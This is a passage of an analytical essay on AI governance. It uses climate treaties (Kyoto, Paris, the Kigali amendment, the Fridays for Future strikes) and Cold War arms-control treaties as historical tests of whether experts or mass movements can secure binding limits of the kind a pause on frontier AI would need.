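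In June 1988, during a heatwave and drought in the United States, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that human activity was already warming the planet. He and the climate researcher Stephen Schneider drew a lot of criticism for describing current extreme weather as a sign of man-made warming. They were advocacy scientists, much as Sherwood Rowland had been on ozone.

Governments then moved fairly quickly. In 1992, seven years after Villach, they adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change at a summit in Rio de Janeiro. By comparison, eleven years had passed between Rowland and Molina's paper and the Vienna Convention. The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* lists the climate convention among the first international agreements on the subject. The convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic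 interference with the climate system", but it does not define that level or cap any country's emissions. No mass campaign had pushed for it, so experts and friendly officials deserve most of the credit for this stage.

### How the IPCC agrees on its words

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Its architects modelled it on the joint ozone assessments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), which proposes a similar effort for AI, describes the procedure. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau then picks the authors for their knowledge of the subject, aiming for a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines, and sorts them into three working groups on the physical science, the impacts and the ways of cutting emissions. The authors meet repeatedly and, instead of voting, argue until they reach a wording that all of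 them can accept. Drafts go through several rounds of outside review, and government delegates then negotiate the wording of the summary that ministers will read.

When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cannot agree on one answer, it uses words with fixed numerical meanings. In its fifth report, the panel judged that climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, was "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5°C, meaning a chance of at least 66%. It called a figure below 1°C "extremely unlikely", a chance of at most 5%, and one above 6°C "very unlikely", at most 10%. Grundmann complained in 2018 that this range ran from a minimal problem to a catastrophic one and gave governments little help. In 2021 the panel narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C.

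The IPCC describes its findings as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. This makes climate an imperfect test of Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities, because a shared policy aim is one of the four features that define such a community. Haas also expects little from government-appointed experts. Grundmann nevertheless treats the IPCC as an epistemic community that its founders built deliberately, and he blames it for much of what went wrong afterwards.

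### Kyoto and the Senate

The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in December 1997, set the limits. Industrial countries agreed to bring their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, and the largest emitters among them promised cuts of 6 to 8%. Developing countries accepted no limits. Scientists working with the IPCC had estimated that stabilising the climate would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by more than 60%. So the Kyoto target, like the first targets for sulphur and CFCs, came from bargaining.

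The United States Senate had already made American ratification of the Kyoto Protocol very unlikely. On 25 July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind industrial countries without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate. President Bill Clinton told the United Nations that summer that "the science is clear and compelling", and in the autumn his administration campaigned to build public support for a treaty. The administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

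Haas's theory fits only the first half of this episode. Expert advice had persuaded the president, as it had persuaded George Shultz on ozone, but not the Senate. Senators heard from coal, oil and power companies that were paying sceptical scientists, and from few voters who cared. Gallup found that 24% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming that year. PauseAI's imaginary parliamentarian fairly describes many of these senators.

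Senators also objected to Kyoto's exemption for developing countries, but this was probably not the decisive objection. The Montreal Protocol had also treated poorer countries more gently, and the Senate ratified it in 1988. But American firms expected to sell substitutes for the chemicals Montreal restricted, and that treaty hurt competitors in countries that stayed outside it. Kyoto offered American industry neither advantage.

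When governments met in The Hague in November 2000 to settle the Kyoto Protocol's rules, the negotiators no longer disagreed much about the science. The European Union and the United States argued over how much of its target a country could meet by buying permits abroad or planting trees, and American environmental groups were also divided on this. Frank Loy, who led the American delegation, explained his position to the Washington Post: "Nations can only negotiate abroad what they believe they can ratify at home."

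The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States. Its record resembles that of the first sulphur protocol. Grundmann notes that by 2001 only Britain and Germany had made significant progress, largely because British mines had closed and East German industry had collapsed. Canada was far above its target and announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

### Did the IPCC silence the advocates?

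Grundmann attributes the American refusal to the experts having organised themselves too well. Before 1988, a few climate scientists had publicly demanded action and taken abuse for it. Once the IPCC existed, he argues, most of this stopped, because researchers had gained a well-funded international field and would not go beyond the official consensus. Late in 1999, after a draft had leaked, the heads of one working group advised their authors to answer the press with "no comment", because anything more might be taken for personal bias.

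Sceptics were under no such restraint. They appeared in newspapers and on television, and the only response was a consensus statement that Grundmann calls "the least common denominator", with no equally determined opponents to argue against them. The American public stayed calm, so American negotiators had no reason to fear it. During the ozone talks, American officials and campaigners had tried to influence the press and parliaments of reluctant countries. European governments did nothing similar in the United States, perhaps because they trusted the IPCC to persuade everyone.

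His main evidence is a count of newspaper articles on global warming around four climate conferences between 1995 and 2001. Germany's Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung ran 158, Britain's Financial Times 118 and the New York Times 83. But Germany hosted two of the four conferences. In the month around Kyoto, the only one of the four that produced a new treaty, the New York Times ran slightly more articles than the Frankfurt paper, 53 to 50, and the United States still did not ratify the protocol.

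Climate scientists were not completely silent either. In 2008 Hansen was a lead author of a paper that proposed bringing carbon dioxide below 350 parts per million, and a campaign group named itself after the number. By 2018 Grundmann himself listed outspoken scientists as something the ozone and climate cases had in common. A narrower version of his argument is still useful. A body that governments help to appoint, and whose summaries they edit, cannot also campaign, so a country that relies on such a body for public debate leaves much of that debate to the other side.

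### Fossil fuels and CFCs

Most people who compare the two cases give the simpler explanation that fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs. A few chemical firms made most CFCs, as a small part of their business. Fossil fuels run transport, heating, steelmaking and most of the world's power stations, and every country depends on them.

Grundmann gave several answers to this in 2002. He pointed out that solved problems look easy afterwards, and that CFC producers had insisted for years that no affordable alternatives existed, until regulation forced them to find some. He argued that a technology central to the economy has more defenders, but that replacing it also creates more business opportunities, which bring in new companies that want change. He added that Europe was already making good progress in replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy, but this point is weak, since he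 himself attributed the British and German cuts to mine closures and East Germany's collapse. He conceded that the oil industry had no company like DuPont, whose change of mind could bring the other producers along. He had some hope for BP, whose chief executive had called for action in 1997, but other oil companies did not rush to follow.

Later events have partly confirmed his argument about new companies. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, according to the UN Environment Programme's October 2026 report, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). So far, though, renewables have mostly met new demand for energy and displaced little of the old supply. Grundmann himself has moved towards the simpler explanation. In 2018 he called climate change a "wicked" problem, one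 with no agreed test of success and no final solution, and wrote that cutting carbon was costly whereas replacing CFCs had cost little. He also dismissed high carbon taxes as unachievable, arguing that governments cannot make energy unaffordable for much of the electorate.

A different treaty on warming gases offers a better test than either argument. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed phasing them down under the Montreal Protocol. A small professional campaign group in Washington assembled scientists who calculated that this could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. The group's lobbyists repeated that figure to ministers because it was easier to remember than the one in billions of tonnes. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed to binding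 cuts in an amendment adopted at Kigali, Rwanda. The US Senate consented in September 2022 with the votes of more than 20 Republicans, and by January 2026 the amendment had 172 members.

Refrigerants involved the same governments, the same Senate and the same underlying danger as carbon dioxide, and nobody marched about refrigerants. But the remedy was cheaper, there were fewer producers, and a treaty with trade measures already existed. This is strong evidence that professionals can win a binding limit when a substitute is ready, even on climate. It also suggests that a lack of advocates, Grundmann's first explanation, was a secondary cause of the failure over carbon dioxide.

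### Paris and the missing "shall"

Governments failed to agree on a replacement for Kyoto at Copenhagen in 2009. The United States would not accept binding limits unless China did, and China refused. The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided this problem by letting each country choose its own target. Its members share the aim of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each must submit a new national target every five years and report on its progress, but the agreement does not oblige any country to meet its target.

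In the last hours of the Paris talks, the American delegation insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the draft's provision that rich countries cut emissions across their whole economies. A duty to cut would have needed Senate approval. With "should", Barack Obama could join on his own authority, which also meant that a later president could leave on his. Paris therefore contains no binding limit on emissions, and the Senate's 1997 vote is one of the main reasons.

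### The school strikes

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old Swede, stopped going to school and sat outside her country's parliament to demand action on climate change. Other pupils copied her, mostly on Fridays, and the movement became known as Fridays for Future. In Germany about 50,000 people had taken part by late January 2019, and an estimated 300,000 took part on 15 March alone. At the movement's height, as many as 1.4 million people protested in Germany, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections*.

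The strikes were clearly a social movement, and they took their content from experts. The strikers asked politicians to listen to the scientists, and the limit they usually named, 1.5°C, was the subject of an IPCC report published in October 2018. They tried to make voters and politicians act on findings that had been available for years, and did not design a treaty themselves. PauseAI assigns movements this same role of pressing for action.

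### Votes

The best study of how the strikes affected elections is *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024). Nobody had counted how many protesters came from each German county, so the researchers estimated the numbers from mobile phone data. For nearly 4,000 climate protests, they looked for unusual numbers of trips from each county to the protest site on the day. They then compared this measure with the change in the Green party's vote share from one election to the next.

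The Greens gained about 0.76 percentage points more in counties where protest activity was clearly above average (by one standard deviation). That was about a twentieth of the party's average share of 15.4%. Turnout barely changed, and the added voters came from other large parties. In a separate survey, the link with protest appeared only among people with children at home.

Counties that were already moving towards the Greens may have produced more protesters, so Fabel and colleagues also used rainfall on 15 March 2019, which kept some people at home and was unrelated to local politics. Where it rained more than usual that day, fewer people protested then and later, and the Greens afterwards did worse. The estimated effect is 0.43 points, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 0.85. A simpler version of the same calculation gives a larger figure that could be due to chance. The strikes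 very probably won the Greens some votes, but the size of the local effect is uncertain.

These numbers also leave out any effect the movement had on the whole country at once, because the method compares counties with others in the same state and election. The national change was much larger. The share of Germans who named the environment among the country's most pressing problems rose from about 10% to almost 60% during 2019. At the European election that May, the Greens won 20.5% of the German vote, nearly double their 2014 result. Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) find a similar pattern more widely, in which the protests increased internet searches and press coverage about climate, and then support for Green parties in Europe.

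Support for the German Greens had fallen to 11.9% by the European election of 2024. That fall in the movement's support matters to a politician deciding whether voters will still care at the next election. But by then there had been a pandemic, a war in Ukraine and a rise in energy prices, so the fall does not mean that the strikes had failed to persuade anyone.

### Speeches and laws

The effect on politicians' speech is easier to measure and smaller. Researchers matched 2.4 million tweets by 553 British members of Parliament, along with the record of debates, to the places and dates of the school strikes between 2017 and 2019. Members with a protest in their constituency were slightly more likely to tweet about climate just afterwards, but no more likely to speak about it in Parliament. Protests should have had an easier time influencing politicians in Britain, because all the main parties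 already supported climate policy and members are elected by constituency.

A University of Oxford study, which used machine learning to sort the arguments in British parliamentary debates, found more change in Parliament as a whole. When a protest took place, arguments of all kinds about climate increased, especially those in favour of action. The researchers credit the protests with helping to create a mandate for the law that commits Britain to net zero emissions by 2050. The two findings are compatible, since a huge national protest can change what Parliament debates even if no member responds to a local march. But the rise alone doesn't show how much was due to the protests, because other things were happening in the same months.

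Experts prepared the limit in Britain's net-zero law and chose the target date. Protesters probably made it easier for a weak government to pass the law within weeks and harder for anyone to vote against it. In October 2018, before the school strikes or Extinction Rebellion had got going in Britain, the government responded to the IPCC's report on 1.5°C by asking its expert committee on climate whether to tighten the national target. Extinction Rebellion, a civil disobedience group, blocked roads and stopped trains in London in April 2019. On 1 May Parliament met one of the group's three demands by declaring a climate emergency, as Quartz's *Extinction Rebellion succeeded where most climate protests fail* (2019) reported. The declaration had no legal force. The committee recommended net zero the next day, and it became law in June.

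In Germany the cabinet announced its climate package on 20 September 2019, the day of the movement's largest demonstration. The law that followed required a 55% cut in emissions from the 1990 level by 2030. Young activists sued because it included little detail on cuts after 2030, and in 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled it partly unconstitutional. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* lists the ruling among the events that followed the protests. Parliament then raised the 2030 target to 65%. Because the judges do not face elections, the strikes deserve only part of the credit for the ruling. The rest belongs to a few plaintiffs and their lawyers, who went to court as NRDC's lawyers had over ozone.

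Frans Timmermans, who ran the European Union's Green Deal climate programme, said it would not have happened without Thunberg and the strikers, according to Impakter's *5 years of climate strikes*. He may have been flattering young people to win their goodwill, but the timing fits his claim. The programme produced a law that requires the Union to cut emissions by 55% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. In December 2025 the Union's lawmakers agreed on a 90% cut by 2040, part of which may come from foreign credits. These are among the strongest binding limits on greenhouse gases anywhere, but the Union was already asking for a strict treaty before Kyoto.

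Research on other protests suggests why willing governments responded most. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) summarises Agnone's study of American environmental lawmaking, which found that protest strengthened the effect of public opinion on legislators, and that the two together achieved what neither could alone. The fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the finding is modest, and it implies that marching for an unpopular policy will achieve little.

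### Backlash

Protest can also mobilise opponents. The Oxford researchers found that arguments for delay and denial increased in British debates, often in reply to pro-climate ones. This was a mild form of backlash, and the pro-climate side gained more.

Mass movements can also weaken climate policy. In November 2018, three months after Greta Thunberg's first school strike, hundreds of thousands of people in yellow vests blocked roads across France, at first to protest a rise in fuel taxes that the government had defended as climate policy. The government dropped the increase in December. The yellow vests had few experts and a clear demand, and they won faster than the school strikers did. They opposed a cost that many of them felt every week, while the strikers were asking for a benefit decades away. Germany also loosened its climate law in 2024, when it stopped holding each ministry to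 a strict yearly limit for its own sector.

None of this shows that the school strikes put voters off. Fabel and colleagues found that the Greens gained support, and found no sign that protest lost them votes locally. The danger for campaigners comes later, when a limit starts to raise prices and people who never went to a climate march organise against it.

### Law students from the Pacific

A much smaller campaign began in 2019, when 27 students at the University of the South Pacific's law school in Vanuatu decided to ask the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. Individuals cannot put a question to the court, so the students lobbied Pacific governments until Vanuatu took up the idea. With help from lawyers and youth groups in other regions, Vanuatu's diplomats gathered 132 sponsoring countries for a resolution, and in March 2023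 the United Nations General Assembly sent the question to the court without a vote.

On 23 July 2025 the judges held unanimously that states have a legal duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, under the climate treaties and under customary law, which binds even countries that have joined no treaty. Each country's national target must reflect its highest possible ambition. A state that fails to act, for example by continuing to license or subsidise fossil fuels, may be committing a wrongful act and may owe reparation.

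The opinion is advisory, so it is not a binding limit, and it gives no country an emissions target. But it weakens the idea that the Paris Agreement left everything to each government's choice, and lawyers can cite it in national courts. The students fit neither school well, because they were too few to threaten anyone's election and too junior to count as recognised experts. They won by finding a government whose country was in danger and asking a question that other governments found awkward to oppose, much as Micronesia had done with HFCs.

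### Washington leaves again

Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020. Joe Biden rejoined a few months later, and Trump gave notice of withdrawal again on returning to office in January 2025. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the United States is also due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027. George H. W. Bush signed that convention, and the Senate approved it, because it required so little.

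The remaining members are falling short. About two-thirds of countries have submitted new national targets for 2035. If they met them in full, world emissions would fall by 11 to 15% from the 2025 level by that year, according to the UN Environment Programme's report. Bringing warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after a period above it, would take a 45% cut. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* puts the plans' contribution at a third of the necessary cuts at most. AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that the world is now on course for more warming than experts projected a year earlier, and that the United States is a large part of the reason.

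Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 on current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. It says progress has essentially stalled for five years, which is most of the period since the strikes. Older scenarios projected 4°C or more, and cheap solar power from China explains a good part of the improvement.

The annual climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without its main agreement. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for a campaign group that speaks for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the Union, which they say threatened to walk out. The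 summit also failed to agree on guidance for what national targets should contain, sixteen months after the court said that countries are not free to choose any target they like. Members of the convention have never adopted a voting rule, so a few determined states can block almost any decision. The Montreal Protocol's members, by contrast, can tighten existing limits by majority.

The expert body, the IPCC, is also in trouble. In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when it should publish its next reports, and they also failed to agree on its budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the countries pushing hardest to publish the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions after 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement next review their collective progress. The panel gained authority in 1988 because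 governments took part in it, but their participation now lets some of them delay its findings.

### Who moved which stage

Experts put climate change on the agenda almost alone between 1985 and 1992. School strikers returned it to the top of European politics in 2019, and by then the scientific findings no longer surprised people. Disasters did less than campaigners had hoped. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by the climate practitioner climatexai, cites Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistan floods of 2022 as disasters that led to no proportionate change. The writer thinks that things began to shift when people outside science took up the issue through strikes, lawsuits and campaigns against investment in fossil fuels.

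Experts also supplied most of the numbers, from the 1.5°C report to Britain's net-zero date. Politicians and diplomats decided whether to make them binding. Protesters had little influence on the wording of any treaty.

Neither the scientists nor the movement won over the reluctant states for long. Where the movement was strongest, governments were already willing, and public pressure made them go further and faster. Protests by German pupils could not change what American senators heard from their own voters. China, which had refused binding limits in 2009, became the largest builder of clean energy, but for industrial reasons and without a protest movement. This is a serious problem for PauseAI's third condition, enough political will in several major powers, because a movement has to exist in each country whose consent it needs, including countries that do not allow one.

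The climate record best supports the weak form of the claim about movements at the last stage, keeping limits in force. The European Union's limits are in law, and its lawmakers agreed on a stricter one in 2025 even though the Greens had lost many of their votes. The United States had only a president's signature on a non-binding promise, and it left the Paris Agreement by sending one letter and waiting a year.

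## Weapons treaties, 1955 to 2021

The treaties on sulphur, CFCs and greenhouse gases put burdens on industry, but none required rival powers to give up a military advantage. A binding limit on frontier AI might do that. Vermeer (2024) notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that some analysts consider AI critical to military advantage and warn that falling behind could endanger national security. Methods that worked for the ozone layer may fail once generals object, so weapons treaties are a necessary test of whether those methods would work for AI.

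Nuclear history gives some reason to expect little from either scientists or mass movements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international body to control the raw materials for bombs and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. One of the works argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping other countries from getting the bomb.

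### Fallout, 1954 to 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout landed on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone, and one man died. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime bomb project on moral grounds, was among the scientists who challenged the official figures. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, press coverage of his calculations increased public anger.

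Scientists opposed nuclear tests in several ways. *Containing science*, a dissertation on American scientists and the arms race, separates those who appealed to the public, such as the chemist Linus Pauling, from unofficial diplomats and from insiders such as Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser. In 1957 Pauling started a petition for a complete ban on testing, which 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks. By January 1958 he had more than 9,000 signatures from around the world. *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) recounts that in April 1962 he protested outside the White House on two successive days, and on the second went in to dinner with Kennedy and the other Nobel laureates.

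Scientists acted as unofficial diplomats at the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto urging scientists from both Cold War blocs to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries did so in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the meetings became regular. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, write that participants came as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments.

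Many people who were not scientists also protested. In Britain the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament marched every Easter from 1958. In the United States the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) formed in 1957, and on 1 November 1961 tens of thousands of women left their homes and jobs for a day to demonstrate against testing. In St Louis a group of scientists and citizens collected more than 250,000 baby teeth and measured their strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that settles in teeth and bones because the body treats it like calcium.

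The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the St Louis baby tooth survey with persuading Kennedy to sign the test ban. The dates do not fit that claim very well, because Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, and the survey's first results were published that November. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* argues that the survey mattered but accepts that Kennedy was already seeking a treaty. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) make the more plausible claim that the survey only played a role in ratification. When Kennedy presented the treaty to Americans in July 1963, he spoke of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones".

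Public anger first affected the American government by hurting its reputation abroad. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes President Dwight Eisenhower complaining in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He was interested in stopping nuclear tests, but the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon were not, and he did not want to overrule them.

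Two events in 1958 broke the deadlock. In March the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, which put Washington under political pressure. That summer experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then held no full-scale tests for nearly three years. The protests had given Eisenhower a motive to stop, and the experts' report let him answer the officials who said Moscow would cheat.

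The experts' agreement did not last. New American data wrongly suggested that the Geneva report had overstated how easily a bomb could be told from an earthquake. According to *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998), Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data at a technical conference held as part of the negotiations. Haas's theory requires experts to share standards of evidence, which the two sides lacked on this question.

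### Why underground tests continued

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1962 the nuclear powers set off a record 178 explosions. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, both leaders wanted a treaty, but they could not agree on how many inspections to allow to check whether a tremor in the other country was a bomb. Nikita Khrushchev would accept two or three a year. Kennedy's officials wanted eight to ten, though he would consider five or six. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

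Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. OpEdNews credits him with persuading Kennedy to make the conciliatory speech of June 1963 that Khrushchev admired, and with writing part of it. Although Cousins came from the movement, he acted as a diplomat in these exchanges.

In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that covered only the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. Other countries could detect such explosions from a distance, so nobody needed inspectors on Soviet soil. Negotiators finished the text in ten days. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* describes how Kennedy separately won the support of the American military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. He also campaigned for public support, which he thought essential for winning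 over the Senate, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Public fear of fallout gave him a receptive audience, which Bill Clinton lacked in the dispute over the Kyoto Protocol.

The treaty was a success for public health. The amount of strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in about four years, although France went on testing in the open air until 1974 and China until 1980. But the treaty barely slowed the arms race. Kimball and Boese argue that by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, it weakened public pressure for a complete ban. American concern about CFCs faded in much the same way after the ban on their use in spray cans. Underground testing went on for three more decades, and the complete ban that states agreed on in 1996 has never taken legal effect.

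### Missile defence, 1964 to 1972

The next major limit came from an idea that few voters would have thought of, that defending cities against nuclear missiles is dangerous. An invented example shows why American strategists came to believe this. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. If the other strikes first with everything, 900 warheads get through and the defence is nearly useless. But if the country with the defence strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, it can stop the 100 that come back. The rival therefore has good reason to build more warheads, or to fire early in a crisis before it loses them.

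Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, traces the influence of this reasoning in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992). He argues that a network of American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control, that their government adopted it as its basis for negotiation, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 put the theory into practice, limiting each side to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. Because nobody had fought a war between nuclear powers, leaders had to rely on theories and models to imagine one, which gave the people who made the models unusual influence.

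Adler describes the experts as several factions with enough in common to oppose their rivals, so they were less united than Haas's definition suggests. He also gives the peace movement a supporting role, because SANE sometimes helped the arms controllers and scientists who preferred disarmament agreed to back arms control as a temporary measure.

The best evidence that the idea spread is that Soviet officials changed their position. When two American scientists presented the case against missile defence at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, their Soviet colleagues were mostly unconvinced. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who replied that defensive weapons save lives. Within three years Soviet negotiators were the ones pressing for limits on them. According to a review by Abrams (2001), Matthew Evangelista's history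 of these contacts, *Unarmed Forces*, follows the growing Soviet understanding through to the treaty.

A simpler explanation is that the Soviet defences around Moscow were poor and the United States was starting to build better ones. Even a Soviet general who thought the American theory was nonsense would have had a reason to stop that competition. The available evidence does not separate the two motives, and both probably mattered.

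Protesters in the United States also made the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty easier to reach. In 1967 the government announced a missile defence called Sentinel, with sites near several large cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Many residents were alarmed to learn that the interceptors would carry nuclear warheads, and physicists who lived nearby helped explain the danger. Most residents wanted the missiles kept away from their homes and were not asking for a treaty. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon moved the project to missile bases in the countryside, and that August the Senate came within one vote of blocking it. Nixon could no longer count on Congress to pay for a national missile defence, so he gave up less by signing a treaty that banned one.

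*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the ABM Treaty appealed to people who wanted to disarm, people who wanted to make war less likely, and people who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. The treaty lasted 30 years, until George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 because he wanted to build defences against smaller states. There was little public protest. The experts' theory had been enough to shape the treaty, but no organised constituency was ready to punish a president for leaving it.

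### The freeze campaign and the missiles in Europe

The nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a pause in AI. In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote an appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, and that November voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that voted on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in its favour in 1983, but the Senate did not. In 1984 Ronald Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union adopted it.

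Protesters in Western Europe had a narrower aim, to stop NATO from deploying new American missiles there. NATO planned to start the deployment in 1983 in response to new Soviet medium-range missiles that could hit Western Europe. In October 1981 about 300,000 people marched against the plan in Bonn. Five weeks later Reagan made his "zero option" offer to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. One of his arms negotiators remembered the offer as a ploy to win over the public. The Soviet Union refused, and the first American missiles arrived in November 1983 despite even larger protests.

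In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to something very close to the zero option. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed that December, eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850.

Reagan's admirers credit his military spending and the missiles in Europe with making Moscow give way. Their one strong argument is that if the protesters had stopped the deployment, NATO would have had nothing to trade. But Moscow gave way only after the missiles had been in Europe for more than three years, and under a new leader, Gorbachev. He also made concessions that the missiles do not easily explain. In 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests without getting anything in return, and he held to this for a year and a half while the Americans went on testing.

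Wittner and others who credit the movement have a stronger case about the American offer than about Gorbachev's acceptance of it. Protest in Europe helps explain why Reagan, who distrusted arms control, proposed to abolish a whole class of missiles, but it doesn't explain why Gorbachev agreed. The freeze campaign had less to do with either decision, though it probably encouraged Reagan to soften his language about nuclear war and to reopen talks. The protesters in Europe failed to stop the deployment but got the missiles removed four years later, in a way they had not planned.

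### Two ways into a government

Soviet citizens could not organise such a campaign, and the officially approved movements there supported their government's position. Scientists, however, could talk to one another and then to their leaders. Evangelista (1995) argues in *The paradox of state strength* that an international community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence in the 1980s. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, whose lawyers were then pressing for controls on CFCs, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install American instruments near the main Soviet test site. This allowed foreigners to carry out monitoring on Soviet soil, which Khrushchev had refused to allow in 1963.

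In his chapter in *Bringing Transnational Relations Back In* (1995), Evangelista argues that outsiders could influence Soviet policy because power was so concentrated, though he acknowledges that a closed dictatorship should have been the hardest government to influence. Few people could reach the leader, but an adviser who persuaded him could change state policy, and no parliament or newspaper could resist the change. When the Soviet system opened up after 1989, the same scientists and campaigners could speak freely but achieved less.

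In a democracy, public pressure could stop a missile site or help a treaty through the Senate. In the Soviet Union, contact between experts was the main channel that outsiders had. Dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists depend on a similar channel into a one-party state.

Private advice from scientists did not reliably influence governments. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected privately to the plan to resume nuclear testing. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues and went ahead. By his own account, Sakharov had more success in 1962, when he suggested to the minister in charge of nuclear weapons that Moscow revive the idea of a ban that left out underground tests. This advice was welcome because it offered the leadership a way out of a problem it already had.

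Some critics also accuse the scientists of serving Soviet interests, describing Western arms control campaigners as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Moscow's attempts to influence the peace debate are well documented, but Kraft and colleagues write that their effect on policy remains far from clear. They add that the influence of Pugwash in general is hard to measure because the group worked informally and many of the government records that might settle the question are still secret.

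The division between democracies and dictatorships is also not clear-cut. Experts mattered in Washington too, as the Geneva report and the ABM Treaty show, and Khrushchev paid attention to foreign crowds when they were useful. Averell Harriman, who led the American negotiators in 1963, thought Khrushchev wanted the test ban partly to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate on an emotional subject.

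### What the governments wanted

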